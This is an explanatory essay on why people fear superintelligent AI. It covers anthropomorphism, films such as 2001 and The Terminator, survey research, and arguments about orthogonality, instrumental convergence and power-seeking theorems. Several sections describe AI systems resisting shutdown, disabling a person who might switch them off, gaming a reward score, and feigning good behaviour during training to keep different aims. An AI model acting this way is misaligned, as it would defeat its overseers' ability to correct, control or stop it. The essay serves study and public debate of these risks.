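The public was also more inclined than researchers to think that impressive abilities require subjective experience. Most of the public thought an AI would need it to work as a therapist or a judge, or to write a complex book. No ability on the list required it, according to a majority of researchers. So when a pollster describes a machine that surpasses humans at nearly everything, many respondents probably imagine something with feelings, though such a machine needn't have any.

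### Imagining a person in the machine's place

Anthropomorphism means attributing human characteristics to things that aren't human. It's often harmless, as when someone says the car doesn't want to start, and it can be a sensible way to guess what an unfamiliar creature will do. People predict a stranger's behaviour by asking what they would do in the stranger's position. This usually works because the stranger also gets hungry, dislikes insults and wants to be well thought of.

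The same method gives a frightening answer when applied to a superintelligence, because people give the machine their own pride, resentment and ambition without noticing. If you were far cleverer than everyone around you, and they made you answer their emails all day, never paid you, and kept a hand on a switch that could end your existence, you would probably come to resent them. You might feel that your talents entitled you to something better, and you would certainly think about the switch. Wiener's comparison with the clever Greek slave has the same weakness, since it also gives the machine human motives.

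Some researchers argue that only creatures that evolved by competing with one another would want to dominate. Even if they are right, people who stop imagining the machine as human may not find it less frightening, because they had also imagined human virtues in it. They may have assumed that something so clever would see that cruelty is wrong, be grateful to its makers, or at least stop when someone screamed. The behaviour of a machine with neither resentment nor a conscience is hard to guess, so a person might reasonably become less afraid of a rebellion and more afraid of an accident.

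### Is it a prejudice?

The economist Robin Hanson thinks much of the fear is a fear of change, combined with partiality towards our own kind. He made the case in several essays in 2023, including *What Are Reasonable AI Fears?* He argues that AI systems would be our descendants in an important sense, because we make them and they learn from what we have written and done. Every generation gives way to another with different values. Someone from the year 1000 would find much of modern life shocking, and people a thousand years from now would probably shock us, even if nobody built an AI.

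Most people calmly accept the prospect of strange biological descendants. Hanson suspects that any horror at equally strange descendants made of silicon comes from the instinct to favour relatives and distrust outsiders. He also doesn't think peace depends on shared values. People who disagree about almost everything live alongside one another because of law, property and trade, and he expects similar arrangements to work with AI.

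The experiments give him some support. Psychologists can measure reactions to robots with questions they first wrote about ethnic and national groups, and a robot's appearance affects how threatening people find it. But Złotowski and colleagues found that worries about safety, jobs and resources often did more to turn people against autonomous robots than the threat to human identity did, which one would not expect if partiality were the main cause.

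The philosopher Joe Carlsmith partly accepts this charge in his essays *Otherness and Control in the Age of AGI* (2024). He agrees that people who worry about AI often describe it as alien, and that an AI might deserve gentleness. He also points out that one popular argument for worry implies more than its supporters want. It holds that a being whose values differed even slightly from yours would, given enough power, create a future you would find worthless. If that is true, you should also be afraid of giving great power to your neighbour.

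Carlsmith doesn't think this makes the worry a prejudice. He recalls Timothy Treadwell, who loved grizzly bears and spent thirteen summers among them in Alaska, until one killed him in 2003. The bears may have deserved his affection, but they were still dangerous. Likewise, someone can object to an AI that kills people or seizes their property without being prejudiced against AIs, because they would object just as strongly to a human who did the same.

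Carlsmith seems right about this, and the comparison to children has a further problem. Older generations usually die of old age, and until then the young mostly let them keep their homes and pensions. The young have reasons to do so, since they love their parents and expect to be old themselves. Law and property protect the weak partly because enough of the strong have reasons like these, and someone would have to show that AI systems had an equivalent. Hanson's argument is much stronger against a person who would refuse even a kind and law-abiding machine because it wasn't human. That person couldn't appeal to danger and would have to defend the preference itself.

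### What an explanation of the fear leaves open

Even if psychologists completely explained why people fear a superior machine, they wouldn't have shown that the machine was safe. A man may be afraid of a dog only because another dog bit him when he was four, and this dog may bite too. To find out whether the machine is dangerous, someone has to examine the machine itself.

Explaining why people feel threatened can still change how much the feeling counts as evidence. If dangerous machines frighten 80% of people and harmless ones frighten 40%, one person's fear doubles the odds that a machine is dangerous. If both kinds frighten 80%, the fear doesn't change the odds. The robot experiments suggest that the real feeling responds partly to signs of danger and partly to irrelevant features. People felt more threatened by robots that could disregard commands, which is relevant to whether anyone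 could stop them. They also felt more threatened by a superior robot with hair and skin than by one without, although hair and skin wouldn't make it better at harming people.

A long history of falls and bites shaped human instincts about heights and snakes. No one has ever dealt with a superintelligence, so there is less reason to trust a gut feeling about one, whether that feeling is calm or fear.

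Strong feelings about new or unpleasant things are sometimes warranted and sometimes not. In the summer of 1858, the stench of sewage in the Thames terrified Londoners, most of whom believed that bad air carried cholera. The disease was actually spreading through sewage in the drinking water, but the sewers the city built to get rid of the smell helped end the epidemics. When the first baby conceived by in vitro fertilisation was born in England in 1978, many people felt that doctors had crossed a line, and some critics had predicted that such children would be abnormal. More than ten million have been born since, and the great majority are as healthy as anyone else.

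The Londoners show that a person can be wrong about how a danger works and right that there is one. The same may be true of someone whose fear of AI began with a picture of an angry robot. Enthusiasm for superintelligence can be explained too. Some enthusiasts own shares in AI companies, and others are ill and hope for a cure, but their hope doesn't prove that the machine will never cure them.

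## What do stories of rebellious machines show, and do they cause the fear?

People who worry that a superintelligence might turn on them often mention a film. In the best-known stories, the machine attacks for quite different reasons, often because of something people did to it or told it to do.

### What makes the machine turn

In Mary Shelley's *Frankenstein* (1818), Victor Frankenstein brings a creature to life and runs away from it in disgust the same night. The creature is gentle at first. It learns to speak by listening to a family through the wall of their cottage, and secretly gathers firewood for them. When it shows itself, the son beats it with a stick. It later starts killing people Victor loves, and tells him that misery made it a fiend.

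Karel Čapek's play *R.U.R.* (1920) introduced the word "robot", from a Czech word for forced labour. In the play, a factory makes artificial workers and sells them worldwide, and governments use them as soldiers. After a scientist gives some of them a more human temperament, the robots revolt and kill everyone except one builder. They spare him because he works with his hands as they do. One of them later tells him that they had to kill and rule to be like people, and advises him to read history.

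The machines in later films usually have less personal reasons. HAL 9000, the computer that runs the spaceship in Stanley Kubrick's *2001: A Space Odyssey* (1968), kills four of the five astronauts. Kubrick barely explains why, but his co-writer, Arthur C. Clarke, does in the novel. HAL's makers designed it to report information accurately, and then its superiors ordered it to hide the purpose of the voyage from the crew. This conflict causes HAL to make mistakes, so the astronauts plan to disconnect it. HAL kills them to protect itself and the mission.

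In *Colossus: The Forbin Project* (1970), the US government puts a computer in charge of its nuclear missiles to prevent war and seals it inside a mountain so nobody can tamper with it. Colossus links up with its Soviet counterpart, launches missiles when people cut the connection, and announces that it will keep the peace by ruling the world. It points out that people built it to prevent war and it has now done so. Like the bottle factory in Wiener's example, Colossus pursues the goal its owners gave it, and they realize too late that they also wanted other things.

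Skynet, the defence computer in *The Terminator* (1984), decides that all people are a threat, including those on its own side. In *Terminator 2* (1991), a reprogrammed robot explains that when Skynet became self-aware, its operators panicked and tried to switch it off. Skynet then fired missiles at Russia because it knew the Russian counterattack would destroy its enemies at home.

The humans in *The Matrix* (1999) no longer know who started their war with the machines. They know that humans blackened the sky to cut off the machines' solar power, and that the machines then began using human bodies for energy. In an animated prequel, *The Second Renaissance* (2003), the conflict begins when a household robot kills its owner, who is about to scrap it.

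In *Ex Machina* (2014), an inventor keeps a robot called Ava in a locked room and plans to wipe her memory when he builds the next model. He is secretly testing whether she can persuade a visitor to help her escape. She passes the test, kills the inventor and leaves the visitor trapped in the building, apparently without anger towards him.

Shelley's creature and Čapek's robots become hostile because people treat them badly. Colossus and HAL are closer to misalignment, since both are carrying out instructions that people should have thought through more carefully. Skynet and Ava fall in between, because they harm people who are about to switch them off or who are in their way. People easily forget these differences, perhaps because they remember images, such as the Terminator's red-eyed metal skeleton, better than plots.

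### Asimov's complaint and some friendlier machines

The novelist Isaac Asimov coined the term "Frankenstein complex" for the fear that artificial beings will turn on their makers. He was tired of stories in which they always did. He argued that people would build safeguards into robots, just as they put handles on knives and insulation on electric wires. The robots in his own stories obey three laws. They may not harm a human being or allow one to come to harm, they must obey orders unless this would break the first law, and they must protect themselves unless this would break either of the first two.

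Asimov then wrote dozens of stories about how the laws could go wrong. In *Runaround* (1942), two engineers on Mercury casually tell a robot to fetch some selenium. Because the robot was expensive, its makers gave it an unusually strong urge to protect itself. The order draws it towards the selenium and the danger there drives it back, so it runs in circles while the engineers' protection from the sun wears out. In *The Evitable Conflict* (1950), machines that manage the world economy quietly damage the careers of people who oppose them, because they conclude that humanity is safer under their care. One character finds this horrible, and another replies that it may be wonderful. They would still disagree even if everyone accepted that the machines were kind.

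Iain M. Banks went further in his Culture novels, which he began publishing in 1987. Enormously intelligent machines called Minds run a civilisation in which people have almost everything they want, live for centuries and can leave whenever they like. The Minds are mostly fond of humans and often funny. Even so, the main character of the first book, *Consider Phlebas*, fights for the Culture's enemies. He knows how brutal they are, but he sides with them because they are living creatures and he objects to a society run by machines. Banks presents the case for this unconditional refusal without endorsing it.

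Hollywood has friendly machines too, including Data in *Star Trek* and Jarvis in the Marvel films. In *Terminator 2*, the robot protecting the hero is the same model that tried to kill his mother in the first film. Duck of Minerva's *Beyond Robopocalypticism* (2013) uses this point against people who blame American science fiction for opposition to autonomous weapons, which can choose and attack targets without a human operator. It argues that these people overstate how uniformly hostile the genre's robots are, and that nobody seems to think of the benign ones when worrying about real weapons. But if viewers remember only the killers, the friendly robots may do little to reassure them.

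### Four hopes and four fears

In *Hopes and Fears for Intelligent Machines in Fiction and Reality*, Stephen Cave and Kanta Dihal surveyed 300 works of fiction and non-fiction about AI and identified four hopes, each with a matching fear.

| The hope | The matching fear |
|---|---|
| Immortality: people live much longer | Inhumanity: people lose their identity |
| Ease: nobody has to work | Obsolescence: people become redundant |
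| Gratification: AI fulfils people's desires | Alienation: people become redundant to one another |
| Dominance: AI gives its owners power over others | Uprising: AI turns against its owners |

Each hope turns into its corresponding fear when people lose control of the machines. A general with a robot army dominates his enemies while the army obeys him, and faces an uprising when it stops. The Americans in *Colossus* experience both within a few days, because the power that makes the computer a good defence also makes it impossible to resist.

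The idea of control fits this last pair best. In Pixar's *WALL-E* (2008), robots have done everything for a spaceship's passengers for so long that the passengers can hardly walk. The ship's autopilot eventually disobeys its captain because of an old order never to return to Earth, but the passengers were redundant long before that. A machine that never refused a command could likewise be such good company that its owner stopped seeing his friends. Someone who cites *WALL-E* as a reason not to want a superintelligence is therefore making a different objection from someone who cites *The Terminator*, and better safety tests would answer only the second.

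### Why a film needs a villain who can lose

Screenwriters usually give a rebellious machine a handicap, because a machine far more intelligent than people that set out competently to kill them would probably give no warning, and the film would be very short. In *The Terminator*, Skynet can send robots through time, but it sends only one to kill a waitress, who crushes it in a factory press. In *2001*, an astronaut disables HAL by removing pieces of its memory by hand. *Colossus* is unusual because the humans lose.

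An audience also has to understand what the villain wants. People know what it is like to resent an insult or fear death, so a resentful or frightened machine needs little explanation. It is much harder to dramatise a machine that ruins people because someone specified its goal badly, such as one that bankrupts its owner by making too many bottles, and few people would pay to watch that story.

These storytelling habits could mislead people. They encourage viewers to expect a dangerous machine to hate them, though a machine may be dangerous without hatred, and to expect a fight that people have a fair chance of winning. Someone who learned about AI only from films might worry too much about robots that look hostile and too little about other dangers. Whether the stories frighten people in the first place is a separate question from how their plots compare with researchers' arguments.

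### Do the films make people afraid?

Paul Scharre, a defence analyst who wrote a book on autonomous weapons, was struck by how often *The Terminator* came up in debates about them. ICDS (2018), a defence think tank in Estonia, quotes a passage from the book in which he wonders whether people would fear such weapons if science fiction had not prepared them to.

The political scientists Kevin Young and Charli Carpenter tested this idea in a survey experiment, which they describe on the website Good Authority. They asked a representative sample of 1,000 Americans about autonomous weapons and about which popular films and series they had seen, including several with killer robots. Half answered the film questions first, so that they would have science fiction in mind when answering the weapons questions. Young and Carpenter also tested whether calling the weapons "killer robots" made people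 more opposed to them.

Neither the reminder nor the label had a significant effect on the public as a whole. People who had seen a lot of science fiction were more opposed to autonomous weapons, especially if they had answered the questions about films first, but this was true only of the most devoted fans. When respondents explained their opposition in their own words, few mentioned fiction, and most gave moral, philosophical or military reasons. Carpenter had argued earlier that the phrase "killer robots" frightens people because the weapons themselves are frightening, and that campaigners were expressing a worry the public already had.

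The experiment is good evidence against the claim that campaigners can alarm people just by using a phrase from a film. It's weaker evidence about the effect of watching films over a lifetime. Someone who has known about *The Terminator* since childhood may not become any more worried when a pollster brings it up again. Autonomous weapons are also unusually easy to fear, because people build them to kill. Films might have more influence on opinions about machines whose purpose is less obvious.

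In the 2015 Chapman Survey of American Fears, which covered 1,541 US adults, people who watched more science fiction were slightly more afraid of robots and AI, with a correlation of 0.06. Researchers measured this fear by combining four questions into a scale from 1 (not afraid) to 4 (very afraid). The average was 1.93, and they classed about 26% of people as afraid. After the researchers took account of age, sex, education, income and employment, watching science fiction explained only another 0.4% of the variation in fear.

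The question about viewing was also very broad, covering fantasy, superheroes, vampires and zombies as well as science fiction. Other fears, including fear of loneliness, predicted fear of robots and AI better than viewing did. Fear of robots and AI correlated at 0.36 with fear of drones, 0.25 with fear of loneliness and 0.23 with fear of unemployment, though some of this may only mean that anxious people tick "afraid" more often.

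For *Media Use, Interpersonal Communication, and Attitudes Toward Artificial Intelligence*, Brewer, Bingaman and colleagues (2022) asked 1,936 Americans in March 2020 what first came to mind when they thought about AI. Only 11% mentioned science fiction, and 35 people named *The Terminator* or Skynet. Far more gave an ordinary answer such as "robots" or "computers". While 13% mentioned a danger, hardly anyone mentioned both a danger and a work of fiction. Those who named a work of fiction were no more or less supportive of AI than everyone else.

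The researchers questioned 1,205 of the same people again that autumn. Watching science fiction didn't predict any overall change in their support for AI, but it did seem to matter in combination with other habits, as the researchers' estimates of autumn support show. The scale runs from 0 (strongly oppose) to 4 (strongly support).

| Other habit | Support among people who don't watch science fiction | Support among regular viewers |
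|---|---|---|
| Rarely or never follows technology news | 2.33 | 2.40 |
| Regularly follows technology news | 2.30 | 2.89 |
| Rarely or never talks about technology | 2.59 | 2.65 |
| Regularly talks about technology | 2.48 | 1.77 |

Consuming more science fiction was associated with greater support for AI among people who followed technology news, but with less support among people who often talked about technology. Brewer and colleagues suggest that the news, which was mostly favourable at the time, made fiction's friendly machines more believable, while conversations tended to be about the frightening ones. They had predicted the pattern for news but had not predicted the direction for conversation. Accounting for these combinations of habits explained less than one extra percentage point of the variation in support, so they don't support strong conclusions.

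### What a correlation can't show

People choose what they watch, so viewing could be correlated with attitudes to AI even if no film had ever changed anyone's mind. Someone who already loves technology may watch more science fiction and be more supportive of AI, while someone who already distrusts machines may enjoy seeing them lose. Brewer and colleagues questioned the same people twice, which helps to show whether the viewing or the attitude came first, but some other difference between viewers and non-viewers could still explain a later change in attitude.

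Stories can also have a real influence even when the correlation is weak. These surveys compare people who watch a lot of science fiction with people who watch little, but those who watch little still know the stories from jokes, adverts and friends. If the stories have made everybody somewhat more afraid, the two groups will report similar levels of fear. To measure that effect, researchers would need people who had never heard of a robot uprising, and there are probably few of them.

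Researchers can avoid the first problem by choosing at random which film each person watches. Appel, Krause and colleagues, in *Meaning Through Fiction*, showed each of 56 students one of two films from 2012. One was *Robot and Frank*, about an ageing jewel thief and the robot that looks after him, and the other was about a man who claims to have built a time machine. Students who saw the robot film had a much clearer idea of what a care robot might do, scoring about one point higher on a five-point scale, but they were not significantly more willing to use one. Both results were much the same two weeks later.

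With so few students, the researchers could easily have missed a modest effect on willingness. They also tested a film with a likeable robot, so the result doesn't show how a film about a hostile machine like Skynet would affect viewers. Appel and colleagues mention an earlier experiment in which people found a robot less eerie after reading a short story about it than after reading a factual leaflet. Fiction can evidently make a strange machine feel more familiar, and perhaps less threatening.

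Pictures from films may have some effect when they support a message. Brewer and colleagues describe an experiment that combined different written descriptions of AI with different images. Support for AI was lowest among people who read a warning and saw menacing machines such as Skynet, and highest among those who read about the benefits and saw friendly helper robots. So a picture of the Terminator above a newspaper article about the dangers of AI may make the article more persuasive, though the picture might do little by itself.

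### What 60 students could imagine

Vicsek and Pinter (2026), in *Envisioning AI futures*, asked whether fiction changes what people can imagine, whereas most of these researchers asked whether it changes what people think of AI. They interviewed 60 students aged 19 to 23 at universities in Budapest, half between October 2021 and April 2022, before the release of ChatGPT, and half between October 2024 and February 2025. None was taking a scientific or technical degree or working in IT, and only 15 said they liked science fiction.

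The interviewers asked each student to imagine a very bad future with AI and robots, then a very good one, without worrying about how likely either was. In a separate part of the interview, they asked what the student actually expected to happen.

The students found the bad future easy to describe. One pictured everything in flames, people running away, a civil war against the robots and a dictatorship afterwards, then said the image probably came from a film whose title he couldn't remember. About a third of the students used a film as shorthand and left the interviewer to fill in the details. One student's whole description of a bad future was "Like the Matrix!"

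Their good futures were much vaguer. One student said that healthcare and education would be much better and every country would be safer. Others imagined conveniences similar to those already advertised, such as robots that washed the dishes or a house that obeyed spoken commands. Some described a good future in detail, but only a few could name a film that helped them imagine it. More than half of the students said the bad future was easier to talk about, and one explained that a world where everyone is happy has less potential for drama.

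Almost all the students used science fiction in some way, and 50 of the 60 brought it up without prompting. Eight said it hadn't influenced them, though seven of those eight had mentioned it. Another student said *The Terminator* had influenced him even though he had never seen it, so surveys that compare viewers with non-viewers may miss part of the effect.

But very few of them treated the films as forecasts. Only two thought science fiction was highly realistic, and six thought it was entirely unrealistic. Most of the rest believed it exaggerated a real problem, and those who thought the worst scenarios were possible tended to place them 100 or 200 years away. A few had become more positive about AI because they found the films so relentlessly negative.

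Vicsek and Pinter call the difference between vivid bad futures and vague good ones an "imagination gap". They think it exists because popular culture has detailed plots about disaster and hardly any about success. The gap could strongly affect how people judge a superintelligence. If someone pictures the risk as a war and the benefit as a self-emptying dishwasher, "no" is the obvious answer, even if they think the war is unlikely.

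The interviews don't prove that films created the gap. People may find trouble more interesting in general. Most can describe a terrible holiday at greater length than a pleasant one, and readers of Dante have generally preferred his hell to his heaven. Vicsek and Pinter didn't ask about a subject that film-makers have ignored, so they can't separate this tendency from the effect of science fiction. Their sample was also small, young and educated, and they say the results can't be generalised statistically.

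The second group of students relied less on films. By then many had used ChatGPT or an image generator, and they talked more about misinformation, unfair decisions and jobs. Some thought these products showed how exaggerated the films were. Others wondered what would come next if a program could already hold a fluent conversation. If films were the main source of the fear, people should have become calmer as they used real AI. American polls since then show no sign that they have, although the news about AI has also become more alarming.

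Vicsek and Pinter add that people may dismiss a real danger because it sounds like a film. Someone who hears that an AI system might resist being switched off may think of HAL and stop listening. In that case science fiction would make people less afraid than they should be, and a survey designed to measure only extra fear would miss this effect.

Ron Theusch, the Minnesota truck driver who mentioned *The Terminator* to the Associated Press in October 2026, used the film much as the students did. According to the Los Angeles Times, he said that "people relate to that" and that he didn't know where AI was going to land. He was much more specific about his own job, describing self-driving trucks running up and down Interstate 35 day and night, loading and unloading. "I can just see that happening," he said.

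## Would a more intelligent machine turn against people?

Most researchers who expect a superintelligence to harm people think it would do so without hostility, as in Wiener's example of a bottle factory that ruins its owner. Their critics answer that only animals whose ancestors fought for mates and food want power, and that engineers would have to be remarkably foolish to build a machine that seized power.

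### Cleverness and kindness

The argument for danger begins with the orthogonality thesis, which the philosopher Nick Bostrom named in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012). It holds that almost any level of intelligence could in principle be combined with almost any final goal, meaning a goal that an agent pursues for its own sake. For example, a machine could be superb at prediction and planning but use those skills only to count the grains of sand on a beach. It "wants" to count them only in the sense that it reliably picks actions that lead to more counting.

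Intelligence wouldn't necessarily stop a machine from counting sand or hurting people, though people often object that something so clever would see that the first is pointless and the second is wrong. A good fraudster knows how his victims will feel when they find their savings gone, and he defrauds them anyway. Bostrom allows that there might be moral facts that would move any fully rational being who grasped them. Even then, a machine could be excellent at planning but lack whatever faculty it takes to grasp those facts.

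The thesis is hard to refute partly because it is only about which minds are possible. A brilliant machine that is kind is as possible as one that cares only about counting grains of sand. Bostrom also thought it would be easier to give a machine a simple goal like counting sand than to give it human-like values. That seemed more obvious in 2012 than it does now that companies train AI systems on vast amounts of human writing.

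### Why a coffee robot might disable its off switch

Instrumental convergence is the claim that agents with very different final goals would tend to seek the same means. For example, someone who wants to be a surgeon and someone who wants to sail round the world will both try to stay healthy and save money, though neither may care about money for itself. Stephen Omohundro (2008), in *The Basic AI Drives*, included self-improvement, self-protection and acquiring resources among these means. He called them "drives", meaning tendencies that a system will have "unless explicitly counteracted". Bostrom finds the word misleading because it suggests an inner urge. He points out that nobody has a drive to fill in a tax return, but most people do it because failing to would get in the way of other things they want.

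Stuart Russell's best-known example is a robot that fetches coffee. He wrote in Scientific American that the robot can't fetch coffee if it is dead, so it has an incentive to disable its off switch, or even to kill anyone who might interfere.

He gave a simpler version in a public argument with other researchers in 2019, reproduced in *Debate on Instrumental Convergence between LeCun, Russell, Bengio, Zador, and More*. The robot gets a reward only for delivering coffee. A person nearby has some small chance of switching it off, and the robot has a button that disables the person. Pressing the button makes the coffee more likely to arrive, so the best plan includes pressing it, even though nobody gave the robot any hatred, ambition or instinct for survival.

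Yann LeCun, who then worked on AI at Facebook, replied that the robot would no longer have a reason to survive once it had delivered the coffee, and anyone could turn it off then. This is true of goals that can be completed, but companies would want a superintelligence for work that never ends, such as running a business or defending a computer network.

A machine might also resist anyone who tried to change its goals. Suppose a doctor offers a mother a pill that would make her perfectly happy but stop her caring about her children. She would probably refuse, because the result looks terrible by her present values. Bostrom thinks a machine would have a similar reason to protect its final goals, whatever they were. Southan, Ward and Semler (2025), in *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, argue that pursuing a goal rationally doesn't require an agent to keep that goal. Someone who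 stops wanting to be a concert pianist isn't irrational to sell her piano. But the mother still has a reason to refuse the pill, because she cares now about what will happen to her children later.

Russell's remedy is to leave the machine unsure about what people want. His slides from the Future of Life Institute (2019) include a theorem that such a machine has a positive incentive to let a person switch it off, since the person may know that it is about to do something harmful.

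None of this shows that a superintelligence would harm people. It would have to pursue its goals persistently, those goals would have to differ from what people want, and harming people or escaping their control would have to be a good way of achieving them. It would also have to succeed, which depends on whether people could stop it.

### How training can produce the wrong aim

To build a modern AI system, engineers start with a network of billions of adjustable numbers, have it attempt tasks and score the results. An automatic procedure then changes the numbers so that later attempts score higher. The engineers choose how to score the attempts, but they don't directly write or choose the goals the system ends up with.

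Designers sometimes choose the wrong score for a program to maximize. *Faulty Reward Functions in the Wild* (2016), by Jack Clark and Dario Amodei, then at OpenAI, describes a program that learned to play a boat-racing game. The game gave points for hitting targets along the course. The program found a lagoon where the targets kept reappearing and drove round it in circles, crashing into other boats and catching fire. It never finished the race, but it scored about 20% more on average than human players.

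In the 2019 argument, LeCun said that people would have to be "unbelievably stupid" to give a superintelligent machine open-ended goals without safeguards, and compared it to building cars without brakes. He also mentioned that Facebook had stopped choosing what to show people by maximising their clicks. Russell replied that if clicks were the wrong objective, competent engineers had already put the wrong objective into a system that reached billions of people. LeCun concluded instead that people make mistakes with every new technology and then fix them. Both readings fit the facts. Which one matters more for a superintelligence depends on whether anyone could still change its objective after noticing the mistake.

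Even a machine that scores well in training may have learned the wrong goal. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022), Langosco and colleagues trained a program to play a game in which a coin always lay at the right-hand end of the level. The program learned to reach the coin reliably, but when the researchers moved it, the program often ran past it to the right-hand end. "Get the coin" and "go right" had led to the same behaviour throughout training, so the researchers couldn't tell from the score which goal the program had learned.

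A very intelligent system would make this problem harder. It might understand what its trainers wanted and know that they would alter it if it behaved otherwise. If it had different aims, it could protect them by behaving well until training ended, and it would get the same score as a system that shared its trainers' aims.

The psychologist Steven Pinker thinks that stories about misdirected machines are self-contradictory. In Popular Science's *We're told to fear robots*, adapted from a book he published in 2018, he considers a machine that is told to maximise human happiness and puts everybody on a dopamine drip. He objects that a machine intelligent enough to rewire brains is supposed to misunderstand an ordinary request. He argues that working out what a speaker means is part of intelligence, and that people clever enough to build the machine would test it before giving it control of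 everything.

Pinker was largely right about understanding. Chatbots now usually understand what people mean far better than a literal-minded genie would. But a system can understand a request without aiming to fulfil it. A tax adviser may know what Parliament intended and still use the loophole, because her clients pay her to reduce their tax. Similarly, the boat program left the race unfinished because it could get its points without finishing, not because it misunderstood an instruction.

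### Two cases out of three

Russell chose the coffee robot's goal himself, so a critic could say he picked one that suited his argument. In *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) considered all the goals a machine might have.

For example, suppose a machine gets outcome A if it lets people shut it down, and can choose between outcomes B and C if it stays on. Suppose also that nobody knows how much the machine values each outcome, and that the three values are independent random draws from the same distribution, with no ties. Each outcome then has a one-in-three chance of being the one the machine values most. Shutdown is the better choice for the machine only when that outcome is A, so staying on is better in two cases out of three.

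Staying on gives the machine more chances to get an outcome it values, so the result holds even if it doesn't value survival. If staying on offers *n* outcomes instead of two, the probability that staying on is better is *n*/(*n* + 1), which is 90% for nine outcomes and 99% for ninety-nine.

Something similar happens if someone shuffles the values 10, 5 and 0 among the three outcomes, which can be done in six ways.

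| Value of A (shutdown) | Value of B | Value of C | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5 | 0 | Shut down |
| 10 | 0 | 5 | Shut down |
| 5 | 10 | 0 | Stay on |
| 5 | 0 | 10 | Stay on |
| 0 | 10 | 5 | Stay on |
| 0 | 5 | 10 | Stay on |

Turner and colleagues base their proof on shuffles like these, so it works for any starting set of values. In any arrangement where shutdown is best, swapping the values of A and B makes staying on best. Every arrangement where shutdown is best therefore has a partner where staying on is best, so shutdown cannot be best in more than half of the arrangements.

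They also define an agent's power in a given position as how well it could do from there, averaged over a range of possible goals. If each outcome's value is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, a machine that has shut down gets 1/2 on average, while one that can still choose between two lasting outcomes gets 2/3. Keeping more options open therefore usually means having more power. In Pac-Man, for example, a player who runs into a ghost is stuck with one final screen, while one who survives can still reach thousands of other positions. Most possible scoring systems would therefore reward staying alive, including ones quite unlike the game's own.

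No real machine fully meets the theorem's assumptions. The theorem applies to optimal policies, which are plans that earn the highest possible reward, in a world with a finite number of states that the agent can observe. For the result about shutdown, the agent must also care only about its average reward over an unlimited future, so a large reward just before shutdown makes no difference. "Most goals" means most of the shuffled arrangements, counted equally, although designers are much more likely to choose some than others. Turner and colleagues acknowledge that designers usually try to specify a good reward. A machine that stays on to choose between B and C also might not harm anyone. Turner and colleagues add that nobody yet has a formal account of when an agent that seeks power will take it from others.

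### When more choices mean less survival

In *Instrumental Divergence*, the philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow also imagines a superintelligence with random desires, but he finds that its behaviour would be much harder to predict than Bostrom suggests. He proves that in any one-off choice between two acts, the machine is equally likely to prefer either. The two-in-three example is consistent with this because staying on leads to a further choice. Gallow agrees that the machine would lean towards acts that give it more choices later. He finds that it would also lean towards acts that leave less to chance and, in many situations, towards keeping its present desires.

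These tendencies can be slight. In one of his examples, a machine facing three options has about a 38% chance of choosing the one that leaves least to chance, compared with 33% and 29% for the others. Even if a machine were more likely to exterminate humanity than to take up gardening, it might still be unlikely to do either.

A preference for more choices can even work against survival. Suppose the machine can take a safe option, which keeps it alive and ends the game, or play Russian roulette, with one chance in six of dying. If it survives a round, it faces the same choice again. Only one plan begins with the safe option. All the others, such as playing once or twice and then stopping, begin with roulette. A machine that was equally likely to adopt any of these plans would very probably start with roulette.

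The game is contrived, and an off switch usually has the opposite effect, because a machine that stays off has no more choices to make. Gallow's more important point is that something can be worth having without being worth pursuing. Being a billionaire would help him achieve many of his aims, but he probably won't try to become one, because he would rather spend the time on other things. Similarly, if a machine's only goal was to bring you milk as soon as possible, stopping to acquire new technology would delay it.

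Some people reply that a superintelligence could gain resources with almost no drawbacks. Gallow answers that a drawback is something an agent doesn't want, so nobody can know what would be a drawback for a machine without knowing its desires. That seems too strong, because delay and the risk of failure would be drawbacks for a great many goals, and greater ability would reduce both. Still, he is right that we can't tell from the general argument how often seizing power would be worth the trouble. Sharadin is similarly sceptical in *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence*. He argues that the case for danger depends on what it means to "promote" a goal, and that the accounts philosophers have offered don't support that case.

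### Does the wish to dominate come from evolution?

Other critics argue that people who expect a takeover have mistaken a trait of primates for a trait of intelligence. In Scientific American's *Don't Fear the Terminator*, published in 2019, LeCun and the neuroscientist Anthony Zador argue that intelligence does not create a drive to dominate, any more than horns do. Our ancestors used their intelligence to gain status and mates, so people assume that intelligence and dominance go together. Female Asian elephants are highly intelligent, yet they live in cooperative groups without clear hierarchies. The males do fight for dominance, because only the strongest can mate, but Zador and LeCun suspect that testosterone has more to do with this than intelligence. In their view, an AI system never had to evolve a survival instinct, so its intelligence can serve whatever goals people set. Zador and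 LeCun worry more about armies using AI as a weapon and about workers losing their jobs.

Pinker compares the fear of a takeover to worrying that jet planes, because they fly better than eagles, will one day swoop down and seize our cattle. He writes that engineers could just as easily build a machine like the shmoos in the comic strip *Li'l Abner*, which are so generous that they barbecue themselves for people to eat.

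These critics agree with Bostrom that intelligence doesn't give a machine its goals. Their point about evolution doesn't rebut the coffee argument, in which the robot disables a person without wanting to dominate anyone.

LeCun answered that goals an agent adopts as a means influence behaviour much less than built-in ones, since otherwise solitary animals such as orangutans would try to dominate too. But orangutans don't make long-term plans to acquire resources, and people do. People have cleared much of the orangutans' forest in Borneo and Sumatra, largely for timber and palm oil. Hardly any of them wanted to dominate orangutans, and many would say they were fond of them.

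Zador made a better objection, that attacking people is risky because they fight back, and a machine powerful enough to win could protect itself in countless other ways, such as putting an impenetrable force field around its off switch. He thought killing everyone would very rarely be the best plan. Russell replied that a machine nobody can switch off is one of the outcomes he wants to avoid. Such a machine might reassure someone who fears extinction, but people would still have lost control of it.

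Yoshua Bengio, the moderator, suggested that the two sides might differ mainly in how much risk they would accept. He said that perhaps LeCun and Zador were satisfied with a 99.9% chance of solving the problem and Russell was not. With about eight billion people alive, a one-in-a-thousand chance of killing everyone amounts to an average of eight million deaths. Few engineers would call a bridge with that level of risk safe, but a more intelligent machine might also help cure diseases.

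### Why a trained machine isn't a random draw

The critics have a stronger argument, which is that nobody would choose a machine's goals at random. A thousand characters typed at random would almost certainly be gibberish, but you don't expect an email from your aunt to be gibberish, because she chooses what to type. A company that trains an AI system to do a particular job isn't choosing at random either. Gallow himself says that a system trained for some task may be more likely to want to perform that task than to want any of the countless other things it could want, though he sets this doubt aside for the sake of argument.

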